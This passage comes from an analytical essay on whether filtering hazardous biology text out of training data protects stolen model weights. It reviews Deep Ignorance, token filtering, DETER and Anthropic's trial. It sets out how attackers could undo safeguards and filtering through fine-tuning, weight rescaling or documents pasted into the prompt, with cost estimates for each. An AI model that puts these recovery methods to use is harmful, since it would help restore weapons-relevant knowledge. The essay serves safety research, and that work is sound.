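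The attack raised the filtered models' scores, but they remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's. In their summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues say they call this "resistance" rather than "robustness" because they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good text.

For comparison, Deep Ignorance treated the unfiltered model with Circuit Breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name Representation Rerouting. A small amount of training on the papers brought the treated model's score back to the unfiltered level. Training on Wikipedia articles also undid Circuit Breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. A thief who repairs a compressed model by training it on ordinary text would therefore probably not reverse filtering.

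Other measurements are less favourable to filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found filtering harder to undo than RMU, but when the filter removed whole documents, as O'Brien's did, undoing it took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU did. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to match its unfiltered counterpart at predicting medical text, about 1/3,000 of the text O'Brien and colleagues used.

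Both of these studies measured how well a model predicts the next word, which depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts. A model may learn to write like a medical journal long before it learns the facts in one. This probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also used smaller models and a different subject. A developer who wants to know how much training would restore the filtered knowledge should probably test the model on factual questions, and ideally on practical tasks, because a thief has little use for a model that has learned only the style of virology papers.

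O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter with false information by having Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and mixing these false versions into the final stage of training. This slightly slowed the attack on one test, but it didn't help on the others and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models still learned the language of the subject from the false papers, which made guessing easier.

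### What the attack cost

The hostile training took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per processor, it would cost $136. Training one of the models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours on slightly older chips, so the attack used around 0.2% as much processor time.

Training cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. The same attack on a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 400 times as much computing and cost about $55,000. The true figure could be lower, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, or higher, because processors in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for each other. Either way, a criminal syndicate with $1 million could afford the computing.

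O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a weak barrier, since anyone who can manage 100 updates can almost certainly manage thousands more at little extra cost. They think the bottleneck may be good text. Because WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, they infer that a thief might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get considerable help from experts. Casper and colleagues are less confident, and write in their 2026 review that it is unclear how much the need for training data would hold an attacker back.

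The $200,000 probably overstates a thief's costs. It paid for thousands of exam questions as well as the papers, and it covered cybersecurity and chemistry in addition to biology. Someone restoring only biology knowledge needs few or no exam questions, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research. Even the full amount would be only a fifth of the syndicate's budget and a minor expense for a state.

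Most of the removed text also isn't secret, because the developer collected most of its training data from the public web and published papers. The exceptions would be private or licensed collections, which an outsider might not be able to get. Knowledge that nobody has written down was never in the training data, so a filter can't remove it.

A thief would still have to find the right text, but could automate much of that work, because a filter built to discard hazardous documents can also be used to collect them. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text that their filter removed. Their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost about $11,500 at the price assumed above.

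There are two reasons to think that fully restoring the knowledge would cost more than this. First, WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in, and choosing text that would help someone make a weapon takes more expertise. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a badly chosen collection would weaken the attack. Second, the attack in the experiment supplied only 24,453 documents, while the strong filter had removed about 34 million from the main training, many of them harmless. A thief who needed ten times as many tokens to close the remaining gap would spend around $550,000 on computing for a model the size of Kimi K3.

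So the data argument probably doesn't hold for a well-funded thief who can hire a biologist. It is more plausible for an engineer with no training in biology, or for someone who buys a copy of the stolen file and doesn't know what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues claim little more than this. They hope resistance will be enough against "data-scarce actors".

### Putting the answer in the prompt

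O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use documents pasted into the prompt. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of hazardous papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the summary at hand. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one.

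The test is easy in that someone has already found the right passage and the model only has to read it. A person planning an attack would have to find many documents, notice which ones were wrong or out of date, and fit them together. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would still offer some protection against a thief who gives the model a search engine.

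Circuit Breaking partly filled this gap. It disrupts the model's processing when the text is about a hazardous subject, so the treated models did badly even when given the answer. Combining it with filtering also made the models harder to manipulate with example questions and answers in the prompt. But fine-tuning easily removes it. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers and then supplied the summaries, both of which anyone with a stolen copy can do, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and Circuit Breaking together.

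In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that this mattered only to a limited extent, because a model adds little when people can easily look up the information themselves. This argument is strongest for a model that only repeats what it reads. A better model can explain a paper to someone who would never have understood it, or notice that a step is missing. O'Brien has since dropped the argument as a product of the chatbots of its time, and warned in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing material. Someone who steals a closed model can do the same.

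The ability to use supplied information is an advantage in a closed model that hasn't been stolen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted customers. A vaccine researcher would then regain access to much of the lost knowledge, while a thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

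But a database is much easier to steal than a model. The hazardous WMDP papers come to about 150 million tokens, or roughly 0.6 gigabytes of plain text. At 56 kilobits per second, the slowest hidden connection in Brown and colleagues' calculations, copying the papers would take about a day, compared with 6,000 days for the full model in those calculations. A company that adopted this design would need to guard the database at least as carefully as the weights, and preferably store the two on different systems.

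### The challenge from Rosati and colleagues

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues questioned whether the filtered models' resistance had much to do with missing knowledge. They applied their weight rescaling to O'Brien's publicly available unfiltered and strongly filtered models.

A language model decides how much attention each token should pay to another by multiplying two numbers, called a query and a key. (In practice they are lists of numbers.) If *q* is the query and *k* the key, then for any positive α

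*q* × *k* = (α*q*) × (*k*/α)

Anyone with the file can therefore multiply all the query weights by α and divide all the key weights by α without changing what the model does. This takes a single pass through those weights and no training.

It does change how the model learns. Suppose that training adjusts *q* and *k* in small steps of size η, and that *g* is how steeply the error rises as their product rises. One update then changes the product by about

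−η*g*(α²*q*² + *k*²/α²)

If *q* and *k* are both 1, the bracket equals 2 when α is 1 and about 64 when α is 8, so the same update moves the rescaled model 32 times as far. In a real network, the effect also depends on the sizes of the weights and on the rest of the network, so this simple case isn't enough to predict which values of α will speed up or slow down learning.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned all the models' weights for 293 updates on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions with their answers, then tested the models on 100 other questions. They repeated each run three times with the questions in a different order.

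| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After its weights were rescaled, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions and closed more than half of the gap on new ones. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it look more resistant than the filtered model, although it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were scaled, and that filtering may provide little or no resistance.

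That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. They sped up the filtered model but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one, so they compared a tuned attack with an untuned one. With only 100 new questions, the margin of error on each score is large, and the remaining six-point gap could be due to chance. They also stopped after 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original attack, and used plain gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every weight. Many training methods adjust the step for each weight, and rescaling could affect those methods quite differently.

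The choice of training material is a more serious problem. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on papers that contain the missing facts, whereas Rosati and colleagues used questions from the benchmark itself, including those a model can answer without knowing any biology. Deeb and Roger's control experiment with invented birth years suggests that learning the answers to one set of questions shouldn't teach a model many of the facts behind another set. However, the rescaled filtered model got 54% of the new questions right, up from about 40% on the whole benchmark before this training. Some of the questions overlap in subject, but much of the gain probably came from learning how to take the test. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored about 46%, slightly more than the filtered model got without rescaling.

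Still, rescaling takes a thief almost no effort, so a developer can't ignore it when estimating how hard the removed knowledge would be to recover. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the risk, and that other kinds of tampering would probably recover more.

### Why missing knowledge can come back quickly

How fast a model learns something depends heavily on what it has already learned. A medical student and a ten-year-old may both know nothing about a particular virus, but the student will learn about it much faster. A filtered model is like the student, because it has still learned general biology and chemistry and has a good command of English.

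Rosati and colleagues show this in BERT-Tiny, a small language model they trained to sort news stories into categories. A version that had received only general training learned two of the categories in about 75 updates, while a version with random weights failed to learn them in 1,000. Neither had been taught the task beforehand, so the difference must come from the general training.

The researchers also taught one version of the model the two categories and then removed them with unlearning. This version needed about 252 updates to relearn them, more than three times as many as the version that had never been taught them. This shows that lacking knowledge and being slow to learn it are separate properties, but it isn't evidence that unlearning beats filtering, because the untaught version was also much worse at the other categories. In a single comparison, rescaling the queries and keys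 cut the unlearned model's recovery from 280 updates to 25.

The timing of training matters as well. Rosati and colleagues work through a model with a single weight that starts at zero and sees one harmful example, labelled either +1 or −1, followed by *m* harmless ones that pull the weight back towards zero. If η is the step size, what remains of the harmful example at the end is

±η(1 − η)<sup>*m*</sup>

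With a step size of 0.1, the weight is 0.1 away from zero right after the harmful example and only about 0.0005 away after 50 harmless ones. Its sign still reveals the label exactly, so no information is lost, but the model behaves almost as if it had never seen the example and takes longer to relearn it. In experiments with a 160-million-weight model, recovery also tended to be faster when the target text came later in training. If this holds for larger models, a developer who can't filter everything equally well should filter the last stages most carefully.

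Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still slow an attack in practice. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. A fairer test would involve finding the fastest scaling for each model, training both models on the hazardous papers for the full 10,000 updates, and testing them only on the 868 harder questions. Three runs for each of the four combinations of model and scaling would cost about $1,600 at the price assumed above, not including the search for the fastest scaling.

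## Whether protection grows with model size: token filtering and DETER

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. If filtering gets stronger as models grow, small experiments understate how well it would protect a frontier developer's models. If it gets weaker, it will fail on the models most worth stealing. Two research teams have looked for the trend by training the same kind of model at several sizes. Both report encouraging results, but the most striking number doesn't measure what a thief would have to spend.

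### Removing words instead of documents

O'Brien and colleagues' filter kept or discarded whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered single tokens, because knowledge of a subject is scattered across text that is mostly about something else. Only about 23% of their web documents contained no medical tokens at all. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes harmless text and still leaves medical phrases in the documents it keeps. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from quotations in English pages.

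To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and had Claude pick out the medical ones. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the mark to related neighbouring tokens, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the training text.

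The experiments used two kinds of filtering. With masking, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it. Removal disrupts the sentence but leaves the model less medical content to learn from.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, whereas models of up to 1.8 billion weights can learn enough medicine to test. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the model was supposed to keep. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering slightly lowered the models' biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other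 subjects.

Token removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measure filtering by how much of the training computing it wastes on the unwanted subject:

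slowdown = *C*<sub>filtered</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>unfiltered</sub>

The slowdown is *C*<sub>filtered</sub> / *C*<sub>unfiltered</sub>, where *C*<sub>filtered</sub> is the compute used to train the filtered model and *C*<sub>unfiltered</sub> is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and around 30 for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

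The slowdown can also be expressed as a difference in model size. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so a model with twice the weights also got twice the text and used four times the computing. Because computing grows with the square of model size, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. Token filtering left the model with 1.8 billion weights about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with 21 million, while document filtering left it about as good as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

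The smallest model in the series had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating the measured curve to smaller models. The true figure could be quite different without changing the conclusion that the slowdown is large and grows with model size.

The slowdown is the penalty for trying to learn medicine without medical text. Somebody who steals the finished model can supply the text.

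### What it takes to put the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford tested this separately by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. According to Marosi and Antal's summary of these results in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), this took less than 0.2% as much text as the original training, and the share fell as the models grew. For the largest model, 0.2% would be about 72 million tokens. A thief could therefore undo a 7,000-fold slowdown with less than a five-hundredth of the compute used to train the model.

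Filtering's lead over unlearning grew with model size. Every method became easier to undo in larger models, relative to the original training, but the resistance of RMU, the unlearning method, fell fastest. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing masking took three times as much text as undoing RMU, and undoing token removal took 13 times as much. Token removal took nearly nine times as much text to undo as document filtering, which is probably the most useful result for a developer choosing between them. Glarou and Jaggi later found a much smaller advantage, about two to one at a billion weights.

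A developer can't save much effort by filtering during only part of training. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of the text unfiltered, the slowdown fell about tenfold. They did not test stopping the filter early, so their result doesn't show which part of training matters most.

### How DETER pushes the model away

Filtering gives a model no guidance on how to treat the missing subject. DETER adds some, using the documents that the filter has thrown out. Glarou and Jaggi ranked web documents by how medical they were and removed the top 20% of the text. They then trained on what remained, and after every 50 ordinary steps took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical quarter of the removed text. In simplified form:

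ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇*L*(permitted text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + *c*η∇*L*(medical text)

θ stands for the weights, *L* for the model's error in predicting the next token, ∇*L* for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for the step size. The ordinary step makes the model better at permitted text, and the suppression step makes it worse at medical text. The multiplier *c* was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. All this added only about 2% to the computing.

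The training software keeps running averages of past steps to guide the next one, and Glarou and Jaggi found that the two kinds of step need separate averages. Sharing them made the model much worse at biology. It also made the model look far worse at medicine after training, but nearly all of that extra deficit vanished within the first few steps of an attack.

The attack again fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as its unfiltered counterpart did. The table gives the number of tokens this took.

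| Weights | Document filtering alone | Token filtering alone | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

The last column rises partly because document filtering got weaker. The text needed to undo it fell by about a quarter as the model grew ninefold. The text needed to undo DETER rose more than fivefold, which is a real improvement, but the larger models had also trained on nine times as much text. As a share of the original training text, the amount needed to undo DETER fell from 0.017% to 0.010%.

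These figures probably understate what a thief would need to get facts out of the model, which is part of the dispute over how to measure recovery. At 521 million weights, the attack brought the model with document filtering alone up to the unfiltered model's level on medical papers, but at that point it answered medical questions no better than before the attack.

DETER's advantage was smaller under a longer attack. After Glarou and Jaggi trained the billion-weight models on 16 million tokens, the DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but by then the model with token filtering was about equally bad. They did not test DETER on top of token filtering, which might do better than either alone.

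DETER may also be more vulnerable than filtering to the weight rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used. Document filtering and DETER keep the same documents out of ordinary training, but DETER also uses the medical documents in its suppression steps. Its extra resistance therefore presumably comes from how the model responds to new training, not from less exposure to those documents. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the step size that worked fastest against each model but did not try rescaling the weights.

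### What the model loses elsewhere

Glarou and Jaggi also measured the probability each model gave to the correct answers in subjects it was supposed to keep. The next table converts their results into the geometric average probability per answer token, as a percentage of the unfiltered model's.

| Weights | Biology, filtering alone | Biology, DETER | Other subjects, filtering alone | Other subjects, DETER |
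|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 61% | 36% | 97% | 90% |
| 224 million | 74% | 48% | 111% | 105% |
| 521 million | 67% | 50% | 99% | 84% |
| 1.03 billion | 64% | 55% | 97% | 85% |

Most of the biology loss in the largest model came from filtering, and DETER added fairly little. The loss DETER added shrank with every increase in model size, although the gentler setting used for the largest model may explain the last improvement. The other subjects show no such trend. Relative to their unfiltered counterparts, DETER's two larger models did worse on these subjects than its two smaller ones, even though DETER's error on ordinary web text stayed within about 0.04 of the unfiltered model's at every size. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

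A percentage drop in probability doesn't translate directly into exam marks, and small models are poor at these subjects anyway. But a company whose customers include biologists would want to know whether the biology loss keeps shrinking, because filtering alone already reduced the probability these models gave to correct biology answers by about a third.

### From a billion weights to trillions

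The gap between filtered and unfiltered models could plausibly keep widening as models grow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that it widened up to 5 billion weights. The paper suggests that small models improve mainly by learning how language works in general, which any text can teach, while larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement comes from knowledge specific to a subject.

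Marosi and Antal explain why the same progress can also make the knowledge easier to restore. They withheld the training signal for particular skills, such as getting out of check in chess, and compared the resulting models with ordinary ones that had made equal progress on everything else. For chess, they derived this relation:

*R* = (*f* + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)

*R* is the filtered model's odds of a correct answer as a fraction of the ordinary model's. *f* is the share of the skill's examples that remains in training. τ is how much a model learns about the skill from the rest of the text, relative to what it learns from the skill's own examples. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to 0.014 late in training. With every example withheld (*f* = 0), *R* therefore falls from 0.13 to 0.014, so the gap between the filtered and ordinary models widens as the model improves.

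If the filter misses 3% of the examples, *R* is 0.16 at the early stage and 0.043 at the later one. The missed examples raise the filtered model's odds by only a fifth early on but triple them later. If biology is similar, filtering errors that hardly matter in a small experiment could matter a lot in a frontier model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of filters meant to improve text quality, likewise found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information from very noisy data.

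Errors may also be harder to avoid at that scale. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer building the most capable model yet has no more capable model to get labels from. In their experiments, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate, but it removes more harmless text.

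When Marosi and Antal restored the withheld examples, the models learned quickly, and they needed less text the further they were through training. In one experiment, the training signal for the capitals of countries was withheld from models with 7 billion weights. Near the end of training, one model needed 15% of the text that learning the capitals from scratch had taken, and at the last checkpoint it needed 1.8%. For a second model, the figure fell from 22% to 1.1%. When the researchers shuffled the capitals among the countries, learning the false pairs from the last checkpoint took 12 times as much text as learning the true ones, so the model must already have picked up something about the true answers.

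This is weaker evidence about weapons biology than about chess or capitals. In the capitals experiment, the answers stayed in the text and the models just weren't trained to predict them, which is closer to masking than to removal. Models can also learn a lot about escaping check from ordinary chess games, because the pieces move the same way. Obscure facts about a pathogen may be much harder to infer from the rest of biology. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that passed a filter. Marosi and Antal's experiments with whole subjects are closer to real filtering. Small models trained without documents on astronomy, Chinese or the programming language Rust mostly closed half the gap with 2 to 8% of the subject's text, and that share showed no trend with model size.

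Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that slipped through the filter, or from search results placed in the prompt. They think filtering would still be useful then, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give a classifier more to detect. That detection wouldn't help against a thief, who would run the model without the classifier.

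Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from the studies using different targets. Glarou and Jaggi measure how much text a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model of the same size, which gets harder as models grow. Marosi and Antal measure how much it needs to reach a fixed level of skill, which gets easier. A thief cares about a fixed level, because getting help with a known pathogen doesn't require all the virology skill an unfiltered frontier model would have. A large stolen model might reach the necessary level while still far behind its unfiltered counterpart.

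Even if the favourable trend continues, it gives limited protection. Between DETER's smallest and largest models, the amount of text needed to undo the protection grew roughly as the 0.76 power of the number of weights. Extending that trend to a model the size of Kimi K3, about 2,700 times larger than anything Glarou and Jaggi trained, gives around 850 million tokens. At the prices used for the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the computing would cost about $150,000, still within a criminal syndicate's budget. Finding that much text might be harder, since it is more than five times the amount in all the hazardous biology papers behind WMDP.

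## Anthropic's trial of filtering and its decision against it

Anthropic, which can train much larger models than the teams behind most published filtering experiments, has also tried filtering. It reported encouraging results in August 2025. In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, explained on X why it had decided filtering was not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons.

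### Choosing a classifier

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding CBRN text in training data. The one that needed the least compute counted dangerous names from a list, and another used a simple classifier based on pairs of words. Two more used a language model that had been given harmful documents, either in fine-tuning or in its prompt. If that model predicted a document much more easily than an ordinary model did, the document was probably harmful. The last two used a written description of harmful content. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each document against the description, and in the other, a much smaller model was trained on labelled examples.

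The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude write some. The harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were a helpful-only model's answers to WMDP questions. They scored every classifier except the list of names, which covered only some kinds of harmful content, by a standard measure:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

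*P* is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and *R* is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model, alone or with Sonnet or the list of names.

These scores did not reliably predict what worked in training. When the researchers added Sonnet as a second step, the resulting model did slightly better on CBRN questions than a model trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote for the test. Adding the list of names didn't consistently help either, so they chose the small classifier alone. Other developers could have the same problem, and may have to train a model with a filter to be sure whether it works.

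### What a 33% reduction means

The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. At the filter setting they highlight, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They report this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

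(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

In a test of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would get 337 right and the filtered one 308. If each model answers some questions from knowledge and guesses the rest, knowledge accounts for about 116 of the unfiltered model's correct answers and about 77 of the filtered model's. Filtering therefore removes the knowledge behind about 39 answers, but the score falls by only 29 because the filtered model guesses about ten of them correctly.

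This result can fairly be described as a drop of 2.9 points or as a one-third loss of dangerous knowledge. The second description is more useful for judging a filter, but it makes the experiment sound more decisive than it was, because the unfiltered model, whose size the researchers describe only as "medium", had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the biology part of WMDP, well above either model's overall score.

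It's also unclear what a one-third reduction in accuracy above chance would mean for a stronger model. The same reduction would lower the score of the Qwen3.5 version that got 83.2% on WMDP-Bio to about 64%, roughly what Zephyr-7B scored before unlearning. That would be a real loss of knowledge, but much would remain.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. By Anthropic's measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the model's margin above random guessing on WMDP-Bio by 46% compared with no filtering, and the weak filter reduced it by 42%.

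Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose or natural science at the highlighted setting. Maths results were noisy, with some settings scoring better than no filtering and others worse. Stricter settings mainly hurt chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the filtered text.

The experiment did not test how much of the lost knowledge someone who stole the weights could restore by fine-tuning the model or putting documents in its prompt. Chen and colleagues left that to future work.

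### What Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months before publishing the experiment. According to a commenter on an online forum, the company had already filtered some CBRN text out of that model's training data, hoping to keep the model below the danger level that requires ASL-3 protections, but could not show conclusively that this had worked.

Anthropic's documents neither confirm nor rule out that account. Its *System Card* (2025) for the model mentions training data filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", which could cover a CBRN filter or just ordinary removal of low-quality text. The company's table of ASL-3 deployment measures lists classifiers, monitoring and access controls, but no filter on training data. Developers commonly don't disclose whether they filter out dangerous knowledge. Speaking of companies such as OpenAI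 and Anthropic, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

The second half of the commenter's account fits the record better. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and applied them as a precaution. The main evidence was a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and considered the result too close to be reassuring.

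Another result is roughly what a partial filter might produce. Opus 4 was more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and did much better on long virology tasks. But it beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for Sonnet 3.7. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic considered the grading unreliable and did not attribute the result to filtering. The models also had search tools in tests of knowledge, so they could look up some of what a filter had removed.

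If Anthropic did filter the data, the filter did not lower the risk enough to change the company's decision. Anthropic would have needed to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered Opus 4 to find out whether the filter lowered the risk at all.

### Wei's reasons

Wei first conceded that if a model contained little knowledge of a dangerous subject, nobody would have to worry about jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or theft of its weights, because the model could not help with that subject.

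He then gave three reasons against filtering. Removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Models also increasingly use tools to do their own research, so they depend less on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering the material that models find this way, but that did not give the company enough assurance.

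Wei thought that the company's classifiers defended well against misuse and were easier to adapt to new attacks. Anthropic's tests support the second claim. According to its safeguards report, training a new classifier after someone finds a jailbreak takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, though deployment may add days. A developer who finds a gap in a training-data filter has to retrain the model or resort to unlearning.

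He thought the balance might favor filtering out subjects with little or no beneficial use, or papers about how developers keep AI systems under control.

### The missing evidence

O'Brien replied that such accounts from inside companies are useful, but that people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether its filter was a simple word list or had several stages. He also asked how much related harmless knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether the tests were multiple-choice exams or practical tasks designed by experts.

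Two of O'Brien's questions were about ways to limit the loss of harmless knowledge. A developer can replace the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field, or fine-tune the finished model on safe biology. O'Brien said that replacing flagged documents with general biology text prevented most of the loss in his own project. If Anthropic didn't try this, it may have overestimated what scientists would lose.

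Other commenters pointed out that parts of Wei's explanation were predictions about what more research would find, not results. One suggested that filtering may matter less as models improve, because a better model can infer what is missing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights, although other results suggest that the removed knowledge is also easier to restore in larger models.

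Anthropic could settle some of this cheaply, since training a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost at most about $62,000 at the price assumed earlier. A company worried about describing its data or filter could still publish how much dangerous and how much harmless knowledge each version lost.

Wei's first reason may be consistent with the 2025 experiment. A filter that lowers a multiple-choice test score by 2.9 points could easily have a "relatively small" effect on practical tasks, especially when a search engine is available. Wei did not say whether he was referring to that experiment.

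Anthropic's policy may also have made small effects less valuable to the company. If a filter reduces the help a model gives by a third but leaves it above the danger threshold, the company still needs the same classifiers and the same security. Insurance against theft doesn't have to meet such a threshold, so a partial reduction is worth having if it is cheap enough and the thief can't easily reverse it.

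### Looking up what the filter removed

Wei's third reason would apply even to a perfect filter. One commenter imagined a model that had learned nothing dangerous, kept all its harmless knowledge and resisted fine-tuning. Such a model could still find dangerous papers online and reason about them. To prevent that, the developer would need to train the model not to do it or monitor what it does, and if either worked reliably, the developer would no longer need the filter.

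This is a good argument for a model on the developer's own servers, but it fails once someone steals the weights, because the developer can't monitor the stolen copy. The thief can still use search, though, so the argument also weakens the case for filtering. The simple formula from earlier, *P* = *F* × *S*, gives an estimate of how much. *F* is the chance that the model has the information it needs, and *S* is the chance that it can use the information. Suppose again that filtering lowers *F* from 0.9 to 0.1 and that *S* is 0.8.

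| Share of the missing information that search restores | *F* | Chance of success | Reduction due to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 8% | 89% |
| Half | 0.50 | 40% | 44% |
| Four-fifths | 0.74 | 59% | 18% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that the value of filtering depends heavily on how much a model can find by itself. The *Deep Ignorance* test with supplied summaries showed only that filtered models can use the right passage once they have it. Testing Wei's claim would mean giving filtered and unfiltered versions of a strong model the same search tools and comparing how well they do on long practical tasks.

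### The cost to science

Wei's second reason depends on how much biology a useful filter would have to remove, and nobody has published a figure for a frontier model. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in natural science, but they used a narrow filter and tested with exam questions. Their result is therefore compatible with Wei's view that broad filtering would substantially weaken a model's useful abilities in science. Anthropic points to researchers who use Claude to speed up bioinformatics and automate the design of experiments. These users would probably notice gaps that exam questions don't reveal.

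Classifiers also hinder science. When Anthropic retrained one to stop new jailbreaks, the share of harmless questions it wrongly blocked on one advanced biology test rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, although the company thought more harmless training examples could fix this. Summaries in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describe broader safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5, which also limit access to biology research abilities that could be used for good or harm. So by late 2026, Anthropic was willing to restrict some useful biology. But it can switch off a classifier for scientists it trusts, which wouldn't help if filtering had kept the model from learning the knowledge.

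To get around this, O'Brien proposed that a developer train one filtered model and split it into two versions late in training. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, while registered biologists would get one trained further on the removed text.

The hostile training in *Deep Ignorance* needed only a tiny fraction of the computing used for the original training, so making the second version might also take fairly little, though the hostile training didn't restore all the knowledge. But if the developer can put the knowledge back with little computing, so can a thief who has the same text. Thieves would also have more reason to steal the second version, because it would already contain the knowledge.

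### Theft or jailbreaks

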